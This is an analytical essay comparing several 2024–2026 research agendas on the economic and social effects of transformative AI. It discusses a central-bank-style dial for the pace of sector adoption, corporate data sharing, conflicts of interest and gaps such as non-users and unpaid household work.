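Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal used Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI in a 2024 draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The 2025 version, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, instead defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total-factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total-factor productivity is output relative to the labour and equipment that produced it. If it normally grows by 1% a year, the same workers and machines produce twice as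 much after about 70 years. At 3% a year, doubling would take about 23 years, and at 5% about 14.

This new definition includes speed, so the Industrial Revolution might not qualify. British output per worker grew by only about half a per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, which was fast only compared with earlier centuries. Economists who adopt the definition are looking for a much faster change than the one people usually compare AI to.

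The 2024 draft proposes seven groups of indicators for detecting it, from computing power and energy use to interest rates, workers' share of income and gaps between countries. The economists include one popular milestone among their benchmarks, AI that can do 80% of human tasks, but point out that the list of tasks keeps changing and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800. The final version, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2026, keeps the nine Grand Challenges. The one on transition includes practical questions, such as how to prepare for sudden mass unemployment and whether grants for reorganising firms would make the change less costly.

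Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes how the company will spend $200 million on outside research into what to do about such problems. The five priorities are AI in workplaces, help for people changing jobs, income support, giving workers a financial stake in AI's growth, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for roughly seven to forty. In one suggested experiment, researchers would randomly choose which teams help to design the AI system they use. Another, a "fire drill", would rapidly expand selected training programmes for job seekers across a whole American state.

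The company also has its own research group, the Anthropic Institute. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) lists four subjects: how AI spreads through the economy, new threats, AI in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. The institute will work from the company's internal data and promises to publish more of that data and a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their work. Its findings will also go to the trust that is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public mission.

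Social theorists ask more about power. Nelson wants to know when algorithmic systems deepen inequality and when people could design them to reduce it, and argues that answering this will require long-term fieldwork as well as large datasets. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call for social scientists and computer scientists to work together to study how AI changes bureaucracies, markets and democracy.

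One of their examples shows why both might be needed. Senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators partly by growth figures, so the administrators learned to manipulate them. If senior officials begin to rely on AI summaries of local reports, their subordinates will try to write reports that produce flattering ones. To predict whether they would succeed, a researcher needs to know how a model condenses text and how officials earn promotion. Farrell and Shalizi take as their guide Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and computer science and treated all three as the study of how people and machines process information.

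In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell complained that too few social scientists were thinking about AI. The number of social science articles using AI-related terms grew from fewer than 150 in 2014 to more than 8,500 in 2025, according to Argyle, Busby and Gubler in *AI All The Way Down*. But many of those articles only use AI as a tool, and Farrell also wanted a systematic debate, which a count of articles cannot measure.

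In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White argue on behalf of a 23-member coalition that people spend far too little on preparing institutions for AI compared with what they spend on AI itself. The areas they list include identity checks, courts, education and support for workers changing jobs. The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* has the narrower aim of matching the pace of AI adoption to a country with a very large workforce and a limited safety net.

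### What they take from history

The economists make the broadest historical comparisons. In the NBER article *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which has the same title as the draft, Korinek's main comparison is with the move from the Malthusian age, when population growth used up any gain in output, to the industrial age. The comparison helps in thinking about which resources will be scarce, but much less in deciding what a training college should do next year.

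The Anthropic Institute asks a more usable historical question: whether AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, is spreading fastest where profits are high and slowest where society would gain more than the buyer does. This would happen because buyers pay for their own gains and not for other people's. Researchers could check by comparing how quickly, say, advertising agencies and public health departments adopt AI, and a government could use the answer to decide what to subsidise.

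Nelson uses W. E. B. Du Bois's finding that machines displaced Black American craftspeople who had no political protection. Something similar happened to the handloom weavers. Nelson values such work because researchers can learn from it which questions to ask, and does not assume that the old theories fit AI perfectly.

Weyl and his co-authors choose five precedents: American reforms around 1900, the Bretton Woods agreement on the world economy, the early internet, India's digital identity and payment systems, and online consultation in Taiwan. They conclude that technological change succeeds best when people also invent new institutions. The list consists almost entirely of successes, so it cannot show how often such efforts fail. They do mention one failure, the "smart cities" projects of the 2010s, and they admit that errors in India's identity checks have cost poor people their food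 rations. A fairer test would start by listing ambitious institutional plans without knowing how each turned out.

Farrell and Shalizi mention print and schooling in passing, but no agenda seems to base a research question on the history of literacy or mass schooling.

| Agenda | Main concern | Chief use of history | Data needed | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth and who gains from it | Change from one economic age to another | National statistics, market prices | Economists, policymakers |
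| Anthropic's institute | Effects of AI visible from inside a developer | Earlier general-purpose technologies | Usage records, surveys | Governments, the public, the company |
| Anthropic's fund | Which remedies work | Little; one idea from a 1930s jobs programme | Large trials and pilots | Governments, firms, workers |
| Nelson | Inequality and control | Classic social theory | Fieldwork, open models | Social scientists, the public |
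| Farrell and Shalizi | AI inside existing institutions | Bureaucracies and markets | Studies of offices and of models | Social and computer scientists |
| Weyl and colleagues | Building new institutions | Five cases, mostly successes | Shared data from developers | Governments, companies, funders |
| Government of India | Pace of adoption | Little | Reports from firms on deployment | Indian policymakers |

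### A dial for each sector

Anthropic's institute asks whether AI companies, working with government, could control how fast AI spreads in each sector, much as central banks control inflation. It also asks whether the public would clearly benefit.

A central bank has a target, a regular measurement and an instrument whose effects it roughly understands. The economist John Taylor summarised its behaviour in 1993 with a simple rule:

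interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy is running above its normal capacity. If the gap is zero and inflation is at the target of 2%, the rule gives a rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rule gives 7%, which makes borrowing more expensive and slows spending.

For AI, one possible target is the number of displaced workers that retraining courses can handle. Suppose that AI will eventually displace 100,000 insurance clerks, in step with its adoption by their employers. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the busiest time comes when half the employers have adopted:

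clerks displaced per year at the peak = 100,000 × r ÷ 4

In the fast scenario of Levy Yeyati's model, r is about 1, and 25,000 clerks a year would lose their jobs at the peak. In the slow scenario, r is about 0.3 and the peak is 7,500 a year. If the courses have room for 10,000 people a year, the dial would have to keep r at or below 0.4, so that adoption takes at least 11 years to go from 10% to 90%.

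It is not obvious how AI companies would control the pace at which an industry adopts AI. They could charge insurers more, limit how much they use, or delay products designed for them. But the provider of a general chatbot may not be able to tell which users work in insurance, and an insurer could switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A central bank has no such competitor, because nobody else can issue its currency. AI companies that agreed to restrict sales might also break competition law, which is one reason they would need a government's help.

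Weyl and his co-authors recount that in mid-2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. The episode shows that a supplier can stop access quickly but that slowing it for one group of users is much harder.

India's Economic Survey proposes a version run by the government, through an AI Economic Council. The council might sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills, laws and support for workers were ready. It would also work with firms on a ten-year plan showing which jobs and places AI would affect. Three categories give less precise control than an interest rate but are much easier to enforce, particularly in licensed work. Utah already does something similar with AI prescriptions by deciding when physicians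 can review less.

Slower adoption helps people only if they use the extra time. The handloom weavers' decline took decades, yet newcomers kept entering the trade. A council that held back AI in insurance would also have to warn school leavers against becoming insurance clerks. Delay would also make customers wait longer for cheaper insurance and patients wait longer for cheaper care. The council might therefore also need to speed up AI where the public gains more than the buyer.

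Researchers would first have to show that raising the price of legal AI reduces its use. Suppliers could raise the price in some randomly chosen regions but not in others. Researchers would measure use by surveying law firms, because one supplier's records would show a fall even if firms had simply switched to another supplier. They would then follow paralegals in both groups of regions for several years, including those who left the profession, and record what clients paid and how long they waited. If use fell but paralegals in the higher-price regions did no better than those elsewhere, there would be little reason to build a system for controlling the pace of adoption.

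Even good results would not settle who should control it. Central banks have goals set by law, but a group of AI companies would choose which workers to protect and which customers to keep waiting, while also deciding how much of their own product to sell.

### Who should do this work

Anthropic argues that studying AI's effects on society requires close contact with the most advanced systems, as safety research does. Its staff can see changes in how customers work months before those changes appear in a national survey. Weyl and his co-authors agree that developers have detailed evidence of how jobs are changing, but add that governments lack both the agreements and the analysts needed to use it to design training courses.

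The companies have a stake in the answers, since a finding that AI destroys jobs could lead to taxes or restrictions on their products. They are probably less likely to falsify results than to avoid awkward subjects, as the Manchester Statistical Society tended to do with working hours. One way to check a company's agenda is therefore to look for the questions it leaves out.

By this test the Anthropic Institute does fairly well. It asks whether firms will use AI to watch their workers more closely, and whether workers can keep any power over changes to their jobs. But it assumes that a few companies develop AI and asks who gets to use it, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether a few companies will dominate the AI industry. It also does not ask about paying the writers whose work trained the models, which Weyl and his co-authors discuss.

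University researchers have interests of their own. NBER publishes disclosures with its papers. Agrawal holds shares in a number of technology companies, sits on two company boards and has done paid consulting that draws on his research. Industry funds part of Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford. Weyl and White work at Microsoft Research, and Evans has a position at Google as well as a university chair. Moving the work to universities would therefore not by itself make it independent. These ties do not show that the researchers' conclusions are wrong, and readers can allow for the ties they know about.

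Anthropic's fund partly separates the money from the research because outsiders carry out the studies, but the company still sets the priorities. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million or accept proposals from individuals, partly because it found many small grants hard to manage. These rules suit a large trial of income support, but an anthropologist who wants to spend a year in one planning office would need a larger institution to bundle that project with others.

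Nelson goes further and says there is a strong case for social scientists to refuse proprietary models entirely. Companies do not disclose the training data, they change the models without warning, and they can withdraw access or raise the price. These are good reasons not to use such a model as a measuring instrument, since another researcher might be unable to repeat the measurement. They are weaker reasons not to study one, because most people use commercial chatbots, which research on other systems would miss. Nelson has helped test five widely used chatbots on questions about American elections, and found that their answers were often inaccurate or misleading.

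Independent researchers with access to company data could check published findings, ask questions the company would rather avoid, and compare one company's customers with another's. Companies can object that people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, that usage records would reveal the companies' customers and plans to competitors, and that records of attempted misuse might teach others how to do it. The privacy objection is the strongest, since users never agreed to let outside researchers read their conversations.

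But many questions need only totals, and Weyl and his co-authors point to methods of calculating them without revealing the underlying data. Suppose three companies want to know the total hours law firms spend using their products. In thousands of hours, company A's figure is 40, B's is 70 and C's is 90. A adds a secret random number, say 1,000, and passes 1,040 to B. B adds its 70 and passes 1,110 to C, C adds its 90 and returns 1,200 to A, and A subtracts the 1,000 to get 200. No company has seen another's figure. A and C could still work out B's by comparing the number A sent with the number C received, so real systems use more elaborate versions. None of these methods can verify that a company entered its true number, so somebody has to inspect the records to check.

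A legal right to inspect companies' data would let researchers answer more questions than voluntary sharing can. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. The Indian survey proposes reporting rules for AI similar to those for social media. Anthropic's institute asks which rules and tools would let a broad range of people study real use of AI, so the company at least accepts that it should not be the only one studying it. It would be reasonable for companies to supply the data, for an outside body to choose the questions, and for both to agree beforehand to publish the results, whatever they are.

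### Checking for gaps

The history of factories and schools suggests several subjects that a study of AI could easily miss. The gaps described below are in these seven agendas only, and a research council or national statistics office may still plan to study these subjects.

The agendas include questions about poorer countries but few proposals to test there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask how countries with little technology of their own can avoid being left behind, and whether foreign aid would help. The Anthropic Institute asks what lets a country, region or city gain from AI once it has access. Anthropic says that its fund is global but that the suggested projects are somewhat centred on the United States. One of these projects, reforming unemployment insurance, would do little for the many Indian workers who have informal jobs.

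Schools also get a good deal of attention. Anthropic's fund would evaluate new curricula and follow pupils into work, Weyl and his co-authors want some exams without AI and others that require it, and the Indian survey raises concerns about students who let AI do their thinking. All three address what pupils should learn, but none examines what governments hope to gain by teaching it, as Paglayan did for nineteenth-century schools.

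The proposed agendas only partly cover local government. Anthropic's fund would support regional development authorities in places that AI disrupts. Farrell and Shalizi write at length about bureaucracy, but mostly about armed forces and national governments. Town councils that have to choose an AI system for housing applications without a specialist on staff get much less attention. Municipalities ran many of Europe's early state schools, so studies of schooling that looked only at national policy would have missed much of what happened.

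In these agendas, households appear mainly as recipients of income. The fund's trials of income support would measure family stability and children's development. No agenda includes research on how AI changes unpaid work at home, such as filling in benefit forms, helping with homework or arranging a parent's care, or who in the family does it. Industrialisation changed both the unpaid work and who did it in the families of weavers and spinners, but wage statistics recorded hardly any of this.

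The clearest gap concerns people who do not use AI. Nelson warns that AI-assisted research may overlook people who leave few digital traces, and Anthropic's fund would support pilots that widen access to AI-based legal and medical help. But some people with access refuse to use AI, and others try it and give it up. No agenda covers their reasons, which would help show where adoption will level off. Nor does any agenda focus on people affected only by someone else's use of AI, such as a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with it.

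Companies cannot use their own records to study people who never log in. A standing panel recruited by post or in person could include them. It would cost far less than a trial of income support, and probably too little to qualify for one of Anthropic's grants.
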